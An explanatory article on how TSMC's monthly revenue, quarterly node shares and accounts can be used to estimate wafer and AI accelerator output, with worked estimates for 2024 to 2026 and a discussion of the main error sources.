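# What TSMC's monthly and quarterly disclosures reveal about AI chip production

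## What TSMC makes and what it publishes

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other companies. It was founded in 1987, is based in Hsinchu, Taiwan, and sells no chips under its own name. According to TSMC's annual report for 2025, it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers that year. Some of those products are AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, which are used in data centres to train and run AI models.

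TSMC publishes its total revenue every month and a breakdown by manufacturing process and type of customer product every quarter. It does not publish how many accelerators it makes, but outsiders can estimate the number from these figures. The accuracy of the estimate depends mostly on what the figures leave out.

Chip makers name each generation of manufacturing technology, or process node, after a length, such as 7 nm, 5 nm, 3 nm or 2 nm. These lengths no longer match any feature of the chip, but a smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area. The main AI accelerators use processes at 5 nm or below, where TSMC has little competition. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a dataset on the supply chain, attributes the "vast majority" of world capacity at 3 nm and 5 nm to TSMC. It also describes capacity for CoWoS, the packaging method that joins an accelerator's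 parts, as essentially under TSMC's control. A good count of TSMC's AI chips would therefore be close to a count of the world's, excluding those China makes for itself. TSMC has a smaller share of the whole foundry market, because many other firms make older kinds of chip. The market researcher TrendForce put that share at 72.5% for the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

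Investors want that count because AI chips drive TSMC's growth, and because the chips in production now are the ones Nvidia and others will sell in a few months. Export-control officials need to know how many restricted chips exist before they can judge how many have been diverted. Researchers who add up the world's computing power use chip production as one of their main inputs. People who design agreements to limit AI chips need an independent figure to check declared totals against.

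Epoch AI mostly starts from the chip sales of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon and works back to the wafers, packaging and memory those chips must have used. An estimate based on TSMC's revenue works in the opposite direction. Each method is a fair check on the other where they share few inputs.

### From wafer start to sale

An accelerator begins as a blank wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm (12 inches) across. Machines in the factory, or fab, deposit, pattern and etch many layers on it in a thousand steps or more. TSMC does not publish how long this takes, but the usual rule of thumb for leading-edge chips is three to four months. The finished wafer carries many copies of the same circuit, and a saw cuts it into separate pieces called dies.

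The logic dies do the computing, but they need memory close by. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, called HBM (high-bandwidth memory), by stacking thin memory dies. This also takes months, but it can happen at the same time as the work on the logic wafers.

TSMC joins the parts using a packaging process called CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. It mounts the logic dies and the HBM stacks side by side on a thin wiring layer that carries signals between them, then mounts that assembly on a substrate that connects it to a circuit board. Packaging and final testing add perhaps one or two months, so four to six months is a reasonable guess for the time from wafer start to a saleable accelerator. More time passes while a server maker builds the chip into a machine and a data centre installs it.

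TSMC's own figures show part of this lag. Inventory days measure how many days' worth of production cost a company holds in stock, including unfinished wafers. In the second quarter of 2026 they rose by 7 to 87, which chief financial officer Wendell Huang attributed mainly to the start of volume production at 2 nm (transcript in LSEG, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). A quarter later they fell to 82, which Huang attributed to higher wafer shipments (Chinese transcript in 张, *台积电法说会*, 2026). Over the same three months, 2 nm went from 3% to 8% of wafer revenue. It looks as if TSMC spent much of the second quarter working on wafers that it sold in the third. Inventory days include raw materials and average across all products, from car chips to accelerators, so they cannot show the lag for any single product.

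The lag matters for counting because a half-built accelerator has used some inputs and not others. Epoch AI gives the example of Nvidia's Blackwell chips still in production at the end of September 2025, which had used logic wafers but no CoWoS capacity or HBM. These chips would have appeared in a count of wafers but not in a count of packages.

Customers who want to be sure of capacity pay TSMC in advance. At the end of June 2026 TSMC held NT$234 billion (about $7.3 billion) of these payments, up from NT$190 billion six months earlier, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). TSMC does not yet count this money as revenue. It records it as a liability because it may later refund it or deduct it from a customer's bills.

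Customers also pay for masks, the patterned plates that machines use to print each layer, and volume production cannot start without them. They pay the most for the wafers. TSMC also charges for packaging and testing when it does them. Companies generally book revenue on delivery and collect the cash afterwards. In the third quarter of 2026, customers' unpaid bills to TSMC came to 28 days of sales.

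TSMC's revenue excludes two large amounts, the chip designer's markup and, in most cases, the cost of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Designers usually buy the HBM themselves and have it sent to the packaging line. If Nvidia doubles the price of a GPU, TSMC's revenue from that GPU doesn't change unless TSMC raises its own prices. This makes TSMC's revenue a better guide to physical output than Nvidia's.

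### The disclosures

Most of TSMC's legal disclosure requirements come from Taiwan. Article 36 of the Securities and Exchange Act requires listed companies to announce each month's revenue by the tenth of the following month, file quarterly accounts within 45 days, and file audited annual accounts within three months. TSMC's shares also trade in New York, so US law requires it to file Form 20-F, the annual report for foreign companies. The quarterly press release, management report and earnings call go beyond these requirements, and TSMC is fairly free to choose what to include in them.

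| Disclosure | When it appears | Legal duty | Audit | Finest detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly revenue | Around the 10th of the next month | Taiwan's Securities and Exchange Act | None | One total for the whole company |
| Quarterly press release | About two weeks after the quarter ends | None for the release itself | None | Shares of wafer revenue at 2, 3, 5 and 7 nm, in whole percentages |
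| Management report | Same day as the press release | None | None | Shares for every node, platform and region; total wafer shipments |
| Earnings call | Same day as the press release | None for a quarterly call | None | Growth by platform, capital spending, guidance, and remarks on AI demand and packaging |
| Quarterly accounts | Within 45 days of the quarter's end | Taiwan's Securities and Exchange Act | Reviewed by the auditor | Revenue by node and by platform, to the nearest NT$1,000 |
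| Annual report (Form 20-F) | Within four months of the year's end (16 April in 2026) | US Securities Exchange Act of 1934 | Audited | Revenue shares of the largest customers, without their names |

TSMC's monthly revenue figures come out sooner than its other disclosures and give the least detail. *2026 Monthly Revenue* (TSMC, 2026) is a table with one sum per month (NT$514.8 billion for August, for instance), the change from a year earlier, and a note that the 2026 figures "have not been audited". The release date can slip a little, as when TSMC (2026) announced its June revenue on 13 July. April, May and June add up to NT$1,270.38 billion, which is exactly the net revenue that TSMC (2026) reported for the second quarter on 16 July. Readers can therefore calculate the quarterly total before results day, and the quarterly report adds the breakdown.

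The management report contains the only physical quantity in these disclosures, the number of wafers TSMC shipped. TSMC states it in 12-inch equivalents, converting smaller wafers by area. The report for the fourth quarter of 2025 gives shipments of 3.961 million for the quarter and 15.022 million for the year. Stock Analysis' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TSM)* (2026), a page of company data, lists 15.94 million for the four quarters to March 2026. The count combines all nodes, so a wafer of 2 nm processors counts the same as a wafer of car chips with a twenty-year-old design. No law requires this report, so TSMC could stop publishing the figure at any time.

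The quarterly accounts are the better source for anyone who can wait a few weeks. TSMC's board approved the second-quarter accounts on 11 August, nearly four weeks after the call. An auditor reviews them through enquiries and plausibility checks, which gives less assurance than a full audit but more than the press release has. The accounts are also far more precise. Accounting rules require TSMC to break down its revenue but largely let it choose the categories, and it lists every node and platform separately.

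The accounts are precise enough to show that one percentage given on the July call was slightly off. TSMC groups revenue by end use into what it calls platforms, the largest of which is high-performance computing (HPC). HPC includes AI accelerators along with PC, server and networking chips. Huang put it at 66% of revenue, but the accounts show NT$830.4 billion out of NT$1,270.4 billion, or 65.4%, which should round to 65%. The likely explanation is that the six platform shares add up to 99 when rounded in the ordinary way, and that TSMC raised the largest one to reach 100. One percentage point of that quarter's revenue was worth about $400 million, so an estimate based on the 66% figure starts with an error of around $250 million.

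### The third quarter of 2026

On 15 October 2026, TSMC reported third-quarter net revenue of NT$1,494.24 billion, or $46.72 billion (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). The breakdown below comes from LSEG's and 张's transcripts of the July and October calls.

| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net revenue | $40.2 billion | $46.7 billion | |
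| 2 nm | 3% | 8% | Wafer revenue |
| 3 nm | 30% | 33% | Wafer revenue |
| 5 nm | 33% | 28% | Wafer revenue |
| 7 nm | 11% | 10% | Wafer revenue |
| HPC | 66% | 68% | Net revenue |
| Smartphones | 22% | 21% | Net revenue |

The last column distinguishes net revenue, which is everything TSMC earns in the period, from wafer revenue, which excludes packaging, testing and mask making. In the second quarter, wafers brought in NT$1,073.7 billion, or 84.5% of the total. TSMC put the other NT$196.7 billion under "Others". Advanced packaging probably makes up much of that. TSMC confirmed on its October 2025 call that packaging was approaching 10% of total revenue, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

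Applying a node's percentage to the wrong total gives a large error. In the second quarter, for example, applying 5 nm's 33% share to net revenue gives NT$419 billion, but the accounts show 5 nm revenue of NT$350 billion. The first figure is 20% too high, and any wafer or chip count based on it would be too high by the same proportion.

The headline figures for the third quarter do not state the amount of wafer revenue, so an estimate made on results day has to use wafers' share of net revenue from earlier accounts. This is fairly safe, since that share was 85.2% in the second quarter of 2025, 85.4% in the first quarter of 2026 and 84.5% in the second quarter of 2026. At 84.5%, third-quarter wafer revenue is about $39.5 billion, and the 33% of it from 3 nm is about $13.0 billion. Applying the 33% to net revenue would wrongly give $15.4 billion. The rounding of the 33% alone makes the 3 nm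 estimate uncertain by about $200 million either way.

The 5 nm node matters a good deal for AI because TSMC counts its improved N4 process as part of it, and Nvidia used N4 for its accelerators, according to heise's *Chip manufacturing*. Revenue from 5 nm hardly changed over the quarter, although its share of wafer revenue fell from 33% to 28%. It was about NT$354 billion, based on estimated wafer revenue, against NT$350 billion three months before. Its share fell because total revenue grew by 16% in US dollars, with 3 nm up roughly 30% and 2 nm about tripling, while TSMC was converting some of its 5 nm equipment to 3 nm work.

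The two sets of percentages do not show that 68% of 3 nm revenue came from HPC. They are shares of different totals, and even with a common total they would not show how a node's revenue divides between HPC and smartphone chips, which TSMC does not publish. Neither set isolates AI accelerators. Packaging revenue would be a better indicator, since nearly all leading accelerators go through CoWoS and most other chips do not, but TSMC does not list it separately in its accounts, although it reports node revenue there to the nearest thousand Taiwan dollars.

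## What a monthly revenue figure can show

TSMC's monthly releases contain little besides total revenue. The August release added only the growth from July and from August 2025, and the total since January (TSMC, 2026). The September statement had no details or forecast, according to KSL's *TSMC's third-quarter revenue surges to record, beating market forecast* (2026).

Taiwan's law requires TSMC to report only total monthly revenue, and the company probably has a commercial reason not to disclose more. A few customers account for much of its revenue, so a monthly breakdown by node or product would let those customers' rivals tell that a new chip was coming.

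The monthly total is reliable. From the third quarter of 2025 through the third quarter of 2026, each quarter's monthly figures add up to the quarterly revenue TSMC later reported. It is much harder to work out why revenue rose or fell in a given month.

### The 2026 series

The figures below are in billions of Taiwan dollars. The January to August figures come from TSMC, September's from KSL, and October's from EconoTimes' *TSMC's October Sales Hit Record NT$586.89 Billion, Up 59.7% From 2025* (2026). The last column is each month's revenue divided by the number of days in that month.

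| Month | Revenue | Change on previous month | Change on year earlier | Revenue per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 401.3 | +19.8% | +36.8% | 12.9 |
| February | 317.7 | −20.8% | +22.2% | 11.3 |
| March | 415.2 | +30.7% | +45.2% | 13.4 |
| April | 410.7 | −1.1% | +17.5% | 13.7 |
| May | 417.0 | +1.5% | +30.1% | 13.5 |
| June | 442.7 | +6.2% | +67.9% | 14.8 |
| July | 467.6 | +5.6% | +44.7% | 15.1 |
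| August | 514.8 | +10.1% | +53.3% | 16.6 |
| September | 511.9 | −0.6% | +54.6% | 17.1 |
| October | 586.9 | +14.7% | +59.7% | 18.9 |

TSMC's revenue fell by 21% in February and rose by 31% in March, but its factory output cannot have changed that much. Leading-edge fabs run continuously, including on holidays, and each wafer takes three to four months to process, so February's output depended mostly on how many wafers TSMC had started in October and November. TSMC also could not have raised its output by almost a third in March, because new capacity takes years to build.

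The gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, is further evidence that output did not slump. Most of a fab's costs continue when its machines are idle, so a real slump would have lowered the margin. TSMC (2026) reported a first-quarter gross margin of 66.2%, above a forecast of 63% to 65%.

Nearly half of February's fall came from the shorter month, since having 28 days instead of January's 31 reduces revenue by 9.7% at the same daily rate. Delivery dates can explain the rest, because TSMC books revenue when it delivers. If it had sold the same amount every day from January to March, about NT$12.6 billion, February's revenue would have been NT$352.8 billion, which is NT$35 billion more than it was. That gap is less than three days' sales. A few large shipments that left in early March instead of late February would account for most of it, even if the fabs ran at a constant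 rate.

The Lunar New Year holiday may have delayed some of those shipments, since it fell on 17 February and many offices and freight firms close for about a week. But the holiday can't be the only reason for lower February sales. In 2025 it came in late January, and TSMC still sold less per day in February than in January, according to its *2025 Monthly Revenue*. Because the holiday moves between the two months, it is safer to add their revenue together and compare the total with the same two months a year earlier. In 2026 that total was up 29.9%.

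The number of days also affects comparisons between ordinary months. Revenue per day rose by 2.7% from August to September, but total revenue fell by 0.6% because September is a day shorter.

Phone launches add a seasonal swing to monthly revenue. Apple usually releases new iPhones in September, and TSMC delivers processors for them before and after the launch. Commentators disagreed about how much this contributed to October's record, and TSMC's release did not include enough detail to settle the question. *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成* (黃, 2026) credited the iPhone season along with demand for AI chips and advanced processes. Analysts cited by EconoTimes, via Focus Taiwan, pointed to AI and shipments of 2 nm chips.

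### Currency, price and volume

TSMC's customers pay mostly in US dollars, but TSMC reports monthly sales in Taiwan dollars. If the Taiwan dollar strengthens, the same wafers sold at the same US dollar price add less to reported revenue. Quarterly results show the size of the effect because TSMC reports revenue growth in both currencies.

| Quarter | Growth on previous quarter, NT dollars | Growth on previous quarter, US dollars | Average NT dollars per US dollar, previous quarter to this one |
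|---|---|---|---|
| Third of 2025 | 6.0% | 10.1% | 31.1 to 29.9 |
| Fourth of 2025 | 5.7% | 1.9% | 29.9 to 31.0 |
| Second of 2026 | 12.0% | 12.0% | 31.6 to 31.6 |
| Third of 2026 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 31.6 to 32.0 |

TSMC's quarterly revenue growth was almost the same in the third and fourth quarters of 2025 when measured in Taiwan dollars, but in US dollars it dropped from 10.1% to 1.9%. Anyone following only the monthly releases, which are in Taiwan dollars, would have missed the slowdown. The currency had much less effect in the third quarter of 2026, when it added a little over one percentage point to quarterly growth. The year-on-year gap was wider, with third-quarter revenue up 50.9% in Taiwan dollars and about 41% in US dollars.

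Monthly revenue converted to US dollars still combines the effects of price and volume. Separating them requires the quarterly count of wafers shipped. TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) shows that shipments fell 3.0%, from 4.085 million wafers in the third quarter of 2025 to 3.961 million in the fourth, even though revenue rose in both New Taiwan and US dollars. In US dollars, revenue per wafer rose 5%, from about $8,100 to $8,500.

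Much of that 5% probably came from a change in what TSMC sold. The share of wafer revenue from 3 nm rose from 23% to 28%, and a 3 nm wafer costs several times as much as one made with an older process. Price rises or extra packaging work would also have raised the average. The number of wafers fell even though revenue in Taiwan dollars grew 5.7%, so revenue growth is not a reliable sign of growth in wafers.

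### Growth on a year earlier

Headlines usually compare a month's revenue with revenue in the same month a year earlier. This removes some of the seasonal pattern, but it makes the growth rate depend as much on the earlier month as on the current one.

For example, TSMC's year-on-year revenue growth rose from 30.1% in May 2026 to 67.9% in June, mostly because revenue had fallen a year earlier, from NT$320.5 billion in May 2025 to NT$263.7 billion in June 2025. Revenue in June 2026 was only 6.2% higher than in May. If June 2025 had matched May 2025, the growth rate for June 2026 would have been 38%.

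April's year-over-year growth of 17.5% was the lowest of the year so far because April 2025 had been unusually strong. Between April and June 2026, the growth rate rose from 17.5% to 67.9%, while monthly revenue rose by less than 8%. The quarter's overall growth of 36.0% describes the three months far better than either of those monthly rates.

### Forecasting a quarter

Each quarter TSMC publishes guidance, a forecast of its own revenue, for the quarter then under way. Combined with the monthly figures, the guidance shows whether sales are running ahead of plan. The steps are:

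1. Convert the guidance into Taiwan dollars at the exchange rate TSMC assumes.
2. Subtract the months that TSMC has already reported.
3. Divide the remainder by the number of months left, and judge whether those months are likely to bring in more or less than that.
4. Repeat the calculation with a realistic average exchange rate for the quarter.

TSMC expects revenue of $52.3 to 54.3 billion for the fourth quarter of 2026, or NT$1,663 to 1,727 billion at its assumed rate of NT$31.8 to the dollar. Revenue in October was NT$586.9 billion, which leaves NT$1,076 to 1,140 billion for November and December, or NT$538 to 570 billion a month. October's revenue was above that monthly range, so TSMC appears to be ahead of its guidance.

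The fourth step weakens that conclusion. EconoTimes' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. Reports 59.7% October Revenue Gain* (2026) converts October's sales to $17.81 billion and cites CNBC's conversion of $17.88 billion. These figures imply an exchange rate of about NT$32.9 to the US dollar. If that rate is the average for the quarter, the guidance is worth NT$1,721 to 1,786 billion, and TSMC needs to average NT$567 to 600 billion a month in November and December to meet it. October's sales fall within that monthly range, so TSMC looks roughly on plan.

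News reports usually convert TSMC's revenue to US dollars at the exchange rate on the day of publication, which can mislead. On 13 July, Reuters' *TSMC posts record revenue in second quarter on AI demand* (2026) put second-quarter revenue at $39.62 billion, almost exactly the midpoint of TSMC's guidance. Three days later TSMC reported $40.20 billion, the top of the guidance. The revenue in Taiwan dollars was the same, but TSMC used the quarter's average rate of about NT$31.6 to the US dollar, while the Reuters figure implies about NT$32.1.

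#### How well the method has worked

In November 2025, when only October's figure was out, Taiwan News reported that TSMC's revenue should be between NT$309 billion and NT$327.3 billion in each of the next two months. The actual figures were NT$343.6 billion for November and NT$335.0 billion for December, and revenue for the quarter was NT$24 billion above the top of TSMC's guidance. More than half of that excess came from the exchange rate, which averaged NT$31.0 per US dollar instead of the assumed NT$30.6. The rest came from higher revenue in US dollars. TSMC (2025) had forecast at most $33.4 billion, and TSMC (2026) reported $33.73 billion.

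The third quarter of 2026 is a cleaner test, because the average exchange rate almost exactly matched TSMC's assumption. TSMC had forecast revenue of $44.6 to 45.8 billion at NT$32 to the dollar, or NT$1,427 to 1,466 billion. July's revenue was NT$467.6 billion, so August and September had to average NT$480 to 499 billion for the quarter to fall within that range, and there was no reason in July's figure to expect more. August revenue was NT$514.8 billion. September revenue would then have had to fall at least 6% from August to keep the quarter within the forecast. It fell 0.6%, and revenue for the quarter was $46.72 billion. A reader could have predicted on 10 September that TSMC would beat its forecast, five weeks before it reported its results.

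One month's revenue is much less useful than two months'. The next table compares the guidance with a cruder forecast, the first month's revenue multiplied by three.

| Quarter | Guidance | Actual revenue | Actual above midpoint of guidance | Error of first month times three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth of 2025 | $32.2–33.4 billion | $33.73 billion | 2.8% | 5.4% too high |
| First of 2026 | $34.6–35.8 billion | $35.90 billion | 2.0% | 6.1% too high |
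| Second of 2026 | $39.0–40.2 billion | $40.20 billion | 1.5% | 3.0% too low |
| Third of 2026 | $44.6–45.8 billion | $46.72 billion | 3.4% | 6.1% too low |

Tripling the first month's revenue gave a worse forecast than the midpoint of TSMC's US dollar guidance in all four quarters, with some estimates too high and others too low. The guidance is easy to correct because revenue reached or passed the top of the range every quarter, finishing on average 2.4% above the midpoint. Adding 2.4% to the midpoint for the fourth quarter of 2026 gives about $54.6 billion, and using the smallest and largest margins in the table gives $54.1 to 55.1 billion. This correction is based on only four quarters, all with strong demand, and would presumably fail at the first downturn.

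TSMC's full-year forecast of about 44% growth in US dollars does not narrow this down. It implies fourth-quarter revenue of roughly $53.5 billion, so it is much the same forecast as the quarterly guidance.

As of 5 December 2026, TSMC had not published its November revenue, which is due around 10 December. If that figure is NT$580 billion, for example, TSMC will need December revenue of NT$560 billion to reach the top of its quarterly guidance at an exchange rate of NT$31.8 to the dollar, or NT$620 billion at NT$32.9. At the first rate, TSMC would probably exceed its guidance for another quarter, but at the second, the outcome would remain uncertain until January.

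### AI chips in the monthly total

Monthly revenue is a good early measure of TSMC's total sales, especially once two months of a quarter have been reported, but by itself it provides almost no information about AI chips. For example, October's rise of NT$75 billion over September doesn't show how much AI chip sales changed.

Based on TSMC's platform shares, high-performance computing brought in about NT$339 billion a month in the third quarter and smartphones about NT$105 billion. For either one to account for all of October's rise, high-performance computing sales would have had to grow by 22% in a month, or smartphone sales by 72%. Growth of 72% is hard to believe even in an iPhone season, so phones were probably not the only cause. Many combinations of growth in the two could still explain the rise, and a weaker Taiwan dollar may also have contributed.

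Even if high-performance computing caused most of the rise, the extra sales may not have been accelerators. Any accelerators TSMC sold in October would have come from wafers it started in the spring or early summer.

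## Estimating wafer output from revenue by process node

TSMC publishes the total number of wafers it ships each quarter, but not the number at each node. Outsiders can estimate the missing numbers, because a node's revenue divided by the price of one wafer gives a count of wafers. In full, the calculation is:

wafers at a node = net revenue × wafer share of net revenue × node share of wafer revenue ÷ average wafer price

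| Term | Value for 3 nm, third quarter of 2026 | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Net revenue | $46.72 billion | Published on results day |
| Wafer share of net revenue | 84.5% | Derived from the previous quarter's accounts |
| Node share of wafer revenue | 33% | Published on results day, in whole percentages |
| Average wafer price | About $20,000 | Guessed by outside analysts |

The calculation is easiest in US dollars, because analysts quote wafer prices in that currency. TSMC's accounts are in Taiwan dollars, so figures taken from them need to be converted at the quarter's average exchange rate, which the management report lists.

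The quarterly accounts later give the node's exact revenue, which replaces the first three terms of the formula, but TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices. Even a leaked price list would not be enough, because the formula needs the average price after discounts across every customer and every version of the node.

### Epoch AI's count for 2024 and 2025

The most fully documented public version of this calculation is in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how it built its dataset on AI chip components. It uses these prices per wafer:

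| Price | 5 nm | 4 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $17,500 | $18,500 | $20,000 |
| Low | $16,000 | $16,000 | $17,000 |
| High | $19,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 |

The low and high prices are Epoch AI's 5th and 95th percentile estimates, which leaves a 10% chance that the true price is outside the range. Dividing TSMC's revenue by the median price gives the wafer counts below, in thousands. The last two columns are worldwide estimates.

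| Quarter | 3 nm revenue | 5 nm revenue | TSMC 3 nm wafers | TSMC 5 nm wafers | World 3 nm wafers | World 5 nm wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | $1.45 billion | $6.07 billion | 72 | 347 | 80 | 386 |
| Q2 2024 | $2.79 billion | $6.48 billion | 139 | 370 | 155 | 411 |
| Q3 2024 | $4.02 billion | $6.35 billion | 201 | 363 | 223 | 403 |
| Q4 2024 | $6.01 billion | $7.92 billion | 300 | 453 | 334 | 503 |
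| Q1 2025 | $4.87 billion | $7.74 billion | 244 | 442 | 271 | 491 |
| Q2 2025 | $6.03 billion | $9.33 billion | 302 | 533 | 335 | 592 |
| Q3 2025 | $6.64 billion | $10.81 billion | 332 | 617 | 369 | 686 |
| Q4 2025 | $8.01 billion | $10.08 billion | 400 | 576 | 445 | 640 |

The revenue columns are reliable. For the second quarter of 2025, for example, TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) give NT$187.3 billion at 3 nm and NT$289.7 billion at 5 nm, which convert to exactly the dollar amounts in the table. Nearly all the uncertainty in the estimates of TSMC's own wafer output therefore comes from the price per wafer.

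The world columns also depend on a guess at TSMC's share of world capacity at 5 nm and below, which an estimate of TSMC's own output doesn't need. Epoch AI puts that share at 90%, with a range of 85% to 95%, and divides TSMC's count by it. It notes that the 90% analysts commonly quote may include 7 nm, where TSMC's share could be different.

By this count TSMC shipped about 2.2 million wafers at 3 nm and 5 nm in 2024 and 3.4 million in 2025. Most of them became phone, PC and server processors, not AI accelerators.

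#### The comparison with SemiAnalysis

Epoch AI compared its 3 nm wafer estimates with those of SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, and found that its own were higher in every quarter of 2025. The last column below shows the average wafer price implied by SemiAnalysis's count (TSMC's 3 nm revenue divided by that count).

| Quarter | Epoch AI | SemiAnalysis | Epoch AI higher by | Price that matches SemiAnalysis |
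|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% | $22,700 |
| Q2 2025 | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% | $21,200 |
| Q3 2025 | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% | $22,100 |
| Q4 2025 | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% | $20,800 |
| Whole year | 1,278,000 | 1,185,000 | 8% | $21,600 |

Epoch AI suggests that its fixed price of $20,000 per wafer could be the cause. The average 3 nm price probably changes as customers switch between versions of the process, and prices also vary with volume, contract terms and product complexity. If the true average was above $20,000, dividing revenue by $20,000 overestimates the number of wafers.

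That is a reasonable explanation for a gap of 8% over the year, but it works less well for individual quarters. The matching price would have had to fall, rise and fall again, by 4% to 7% each time, and in two quarters that price is above Epoch AI's 95th percentile. Some of that movement is probably noise, for example from wafers that SemiAnalysis counted in one quarter and TSMC sold in the next.

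Epoch AI's *FAQ* recommends trusting annual totals over single quarters. Timing errors mostly cancel over a year, but annual totals don't correct for a price that is too low all year, and all four gaps are in the same direction. If SemiAnalysis's count is right, $21,600 would have been a better central price for 2025 than $20,000.

### The third quarter of 2026

The estimates below use only what TSMC had published by 15 October 2026, the day it reported results. They start from wafer revenue of about $39.5 billion.

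| Node | Share of wafer revenue | Revenue | Assumed price | Wafers | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm | 33% | $13.0 billion | $17,000–22,000 | 592,000–766,000 | 651,000 |
| 5 nm | 28% | $11.1 billion | $16,000–19,000 | 582,000–691,000 | 632,000 |
| 2 nm | 8% | $3.2 billion | $22,000–30,000 | 105,000–144,000 | 105,000 |

The 3 nm and 5 nm prices come from Epoch AI. Its dataset stops at the end of 2025, before TSMC had any 2 nm revenue, so it has no 2 nm price. The trade press has often repeated a figure of about $30,000 per wafer, which TSMC has not confirmed. It is safer to estimate a maximum. A 2 nm wafer almost certainly costs more than a 3 nm wafer, so dividing 2 nm revenue by $22,000, the top of the 3 nm range, gives roughly the most 2 nm wafers TSMC could have sold. If the price was above $30,000, TSMC sold fewer than 105,000 wafers.

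At the central prices, TSMC sold more 3 nm wafers than 5 nm wafers for the first time, but the two ranges overlap almost completely, so this is far from certain. Revenue at 3 nm was 18% higher than at 5 nm, so TSMC sold more 3 nm wafers only if the price per wafer was less than 18% higher. Epoch AI's median price is 14% higher for a 3 nm wafer than for a 5 nm wafer.

These are counts of wafers sold, which can lag well behind wafers made. TSMC started volume production at 2 nm in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to the transcript in 张, but its accounts show no 2 nm revenue until the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI assumes about ten more weeks between a finished logic wafer and the sale of the accelerators made from it.

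#### Errors from rounding and from the wafer share

Rounding alone could raise or lower a node's estimated third-quarter revenue by up to $197 million, equivalent to about 9,900 wafers at 3 nm or 11,300 at 5 nm. Both wafer counts are less than 2% of their node's total.

Rounding causes a larger relative error when a node is new and its share of revenue is small. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC reported that 2 nm made up 3% of wafer revenue, which could have meant anywhere from 2.5% to 3.5%. At $30,000 per wafer, that is a range of 28,000 to 40,000 wafers. TSMC later reported 2 nm revenue of NT$31.9 billion in its accounts, or 2.97% of wafer revenue, which implies 34,000 wafers at that price.

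The growth rate is even more uncertain, because the shares for both quarters are rounded. Based on the rounded shares alone, 2 nm revenue could have grown by a factor of 2.5 to 4.0 from the second quarter to the third. Using the exact second-quarter figure from the accounts narrows the range to 2.9 to 3.3.

Uncertainty about the wafer share of net revenue matters about as much. Each percentage point changes the 3 nm estimate by about 7,700 wafers. The share has probably been falling, because non-wafer revenue, which includes packaging, grew by 42% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while wafer revenue grew by 35%. If the share fell by another point in the third quarter, the 3 nm estimate should be about 1% lower.

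The price matters much more than either of these. Lowering it from $20,000 to $17,000 per wafer adds 115,000 wafers to the 3 nm estimate, and raising it to $22,000 removes 59,000. The exact revenue in the accounts is still useful, but it barely narrows the range.

### What happens when prices rise

An error in the assumed price causes an error in the estimated wafer count. If TSMC charged an average of $22,000 for a 3 nm wafer in the third quarter, an analyst who assumed $20,000 would estimate 651,000 wafers instead of 592,000, which is 10% too many.

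If the assumed wafer price is always 10% too low, every quarter's wafer count is 11% too high, but the growth rate between quarters is still correct. If the real price rises while the assumed price stays fixed, the estimate mistakes the price increase for extra wafers. Revenue at 3 nm grew by about 28% in US dollars from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. The number of wafers also grew by about 28% if the average price didn't change, but by only about 22% if the price rose by 5%.

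TSMC has not disclosed how much it raised its prices in 2026, a figure that would be very useful for estimating wafer output. According to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei explained on the October call that TSMC sets prices according to where it makes the wafer and with which technology. This implies that a node's average price can rise without any customer facing an increase, because more of the wafers come from an expensive location. For 3 nm, that effect should be small until the second Arizona fab starts volume production, which TSMC expects in the third quarter of 2027.

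Changes in gross margin don't isolate the effect of price rises, because the margin also depends on the cost per wafer and the mix of process nodes. TSMC's gross margin rose from 58.6% in the second quarter of 2025 to 67.7% a year later. Over that year, TSMC shipped 17% more wafers for only 6% more in production costs. That fall in cost per wafer would have raised the margin to about 62% with no change in revenue per wafer. The rest of the increase came from higher revenue per wafer, which reflects the shift towards 3 nm as well as any price rises.

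A better clue comes from applying Epoch AI's fixed prices to 2026 revenue and checking whether TSMC could have made the number of wafers this implies. The first two columns below use exact revenue from the accounts, and the third uses the results-day estimate.

| Thousands of wafers | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm at $20,000 | 389 | 507 | 651 |
| 5 nm at $17,500 | 635 | 633 | 632 |
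| 2 nm at $30,000 | 0 | 34 | 105 |

By these numbers, 3 nm output rose 67% in two quarters. The extra wafers would have had to come from existing fabs, through fuller use, higher productivity and equipment reassigned from 5 nm production, because TSMC's new 3 nm fabs had not yet started volume production. The first, in Tainan, is due to start in the first half of 2027, and those in Arizona and Japan are due later.

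But the 5 nm count barely changed. Equipment that TSMC converts to 3 nm stops making 5 nm wafers, and it generally produces fewer wafers than before because each 3 nm wafer takes more processing. If conversion had supplied most of the 262,000 extra 3 nm wafers, 5 nm output should have fallen sharply.

Higher prices would explain part of this. If both prices had risen by 10% since the first quarter, TSMC would have sold 592,000 wafers at 3 nm in the third quarter, up 52%, and 574,000 at 5 nm, down 10%. That fits the conversion explanation better but doesn't prove it, since TSMC may have had spare 3 nm capacity early in the year and can use 7 nm equipment to support 5 nm. Still, it suggests that the fixed-price count for the third quarter is more likely too high than too low. SemiAnalysis's lower count for 2025 also supports this.

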